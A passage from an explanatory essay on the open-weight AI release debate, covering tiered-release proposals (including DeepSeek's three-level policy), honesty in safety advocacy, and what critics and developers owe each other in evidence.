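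The authors could agree on so much partly because they excluded the most contentious subject, policies on open-weight models. They also left out ways to speed up the development of beneficial open-weight models. People can agree that a safeguard needs more research while disagreeing about whether to publish models before it works. Agreement on research is a sensible basis for a joint paper, but it doesn't show that the disagreement over release has narrowed.

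There is also no evidence that working together changed the authors' minds. People who agree to write a paper together may already have been unusually open to each other's views. In the earlier survey of scholars who had joined adversarial collaborations, about a third said someone's beliefs had shifted. Most of the 22 authors work in machine learning, so the paper is a better example of cooperation between camps than of engineers working with outsiders.

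### Tiered release as common ground

Proposals for tiered release replace the choice between open and closed with several levels of access. Supporters and critics of open weights have both suggested versions, and so have companies that publish models.

Özcan and colleagues worry that releasing a model is irreversible, but they expect open access to remain appropriate for most models. For more dangerous models with clear scientific benefits, they suggest letting only approved researchers download the weights, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank restrict access to their records. Other researchers could experiment in a controlled environment without getting the weights. They also want specialists in fields such as chemical weapons to help design the tests, which would give people outside machine learning a permanent role.

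Thinking Machines suggests stages such as monitored access, fine-tuning on the company's servers and access for approved defenders. At each stage, the developer would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". A model that is too risky today could become acceptable once defences have improved.

The Manhattan Institute, which wants more open models, proposes a trade. AI companies would get the antitrust protection they want in order to cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations.

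DeepSeek, which Hashim had criticised a year earlier, published its own policy on 3 December 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes the policy's three levels. DeepSeek can publish the weights of a model that is less capable than the best existing open-weight model. If the model matches or exceeds the best open one but remains below the global frontier, DeepSeek must test it without safeguards and consider releasing it in stages. If the model is at or above the frontier, DeepSeek must keep the weights private unless it can show a sufficient margin of safety.

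Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) adds that DeepSeek will make these comparisons separately for each area of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological threats. A model could rank behind its rivals overall and still face stricter rules because it is very good at hacking. Approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website won't automatically include approval to publish its weights.

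| Proposal | When the developer publishes weights | Who judges the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | When it has demonstrated that release is safe enough | Developers, under standards from safety institutes and specialists |
| Thinking Machines | When the evidence supports the most open stage | The company, with help from outside testers |
| Manhattan Institute | On a schedule, after the model passes an evaluation | Independent evaluators |
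| DeepSeek | Depends on how the model compares with existing ones | The company |

All four accept that some models may need testing before publication, so an advocate who asks for such a test is no longer making a request that only opponents of open weights support. They still disagree about who should judge the results and what should happen when the results are unclear. Özcan and colleagues would keep a model closed until its developer had shown that release was safe, whereas the Manhattan Institute wants regular releases to be required.

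A common framework doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The joint paper found no mention of staged release in the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open language models of 2025. Some partial forms of access also have technical problems. For example, if a developer kept part of a model on its own servers, every request would have to travel back and forth, and an attacker might reconstruct the missing part.

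### When advice becomes salesmanship

Techniques for getting a hearing can work as well for false arguments as for true ones. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics' distrust of the field was like the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Hobbhahn similarly compared pushy advocacy to a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses.

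The readings comparison could make this worse if advocates used it only to find the most persuasive text. Its most popular text says little about AI risk, so an advocate who chose readings by their ratings alone would leave out her own argument. In the comments under Gates and Burns's post, one person worried about choosing arguments for being convincing rather than true. Another replied that it was fair to begin with points that make sense to the listener and let them think about the implications. He said he would be happy for someone who rejected existential risk to do the same with him.

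An advocate can check whether she is arguing honestly by asking if she would object to a critic using the same method on her. Starting with misuse is honest if she really thinks misuse matters. But asking for a modest safety test while secretly hoping to ban all capable open models is dishonest, and it gives critics a good reason to distrust the next person who asks for a test. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander similarly says that people who support a policy for other reasons should openly admit any damage it would do to open weights.

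Leaving extinction until later raises the same issue. One of Hobbhahn's readers warned that people will keep misunderstanding AI safety if advocates avoid talking about extinction. Hobbhahn replied that he doesn't avoid it but recommends against starting with it. That seems reasonable as long as advocates answer honestly when asked what worries them most.

### Advocates can be wrong too

Another commenter on the comparison of readings said it made a "risky presupposition" that the arguments were correct and only their presentation needed work. If knowledgeable researchers remain unconvinced, they may have noticed a real flaw, which an advocate will miss by treating every objection as a communication problem.

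In conversation, academics told Hobbhahn about research on interpretability and robustness that he hadn't known, and their questions exposed steps he had skipped in his reasoning. Alexander has moved closer to supporters of open release on one point. In 2016, he objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open, when he assumed that anyone with the right algorithm could build advanced AI. He now thinks open weights are less frightening than the scenario he feared then, because people can use a published model but can't improve on it the way a leading company could.

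He also argues against campaigning for a ban now, because governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first small one. He expects AI to make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, which should provide a warning. He admits that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so there might be no attack between those two points. He advises advocates to state an honest prediction about open weights and save political effort for dangers that give no warning. This is mostly a judgement about politics, so a critic shouldn't take his neutrality as evidence that open weights are safe.

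### What critics owe in return

An advocate can follow all of this advice and still make no progress if the critic won't discuss her premises. A critic who says the advocate has never trained a model should also say which of her claims is wrong. Otherwise, the advocate has nothing to correct, and listeners learn nothing about the model.

Critics can fairly ask for evidence of marginal risk, but developers control much of that evidence. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation standards they proposed, and most met none. Developers had not agreed to follow these standards, and a low score doesn't mean that a model is dangerous.

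Information is often missing when people argue about a release. If a developer hasn't tested what its model can do without safeguards, neither a philosopher nor an engineer who has only used the model for ordinary work can supply the result. A critic who wants proof of added risk should therefore also ask the developer for those tests, preferably before it publishes the weights.
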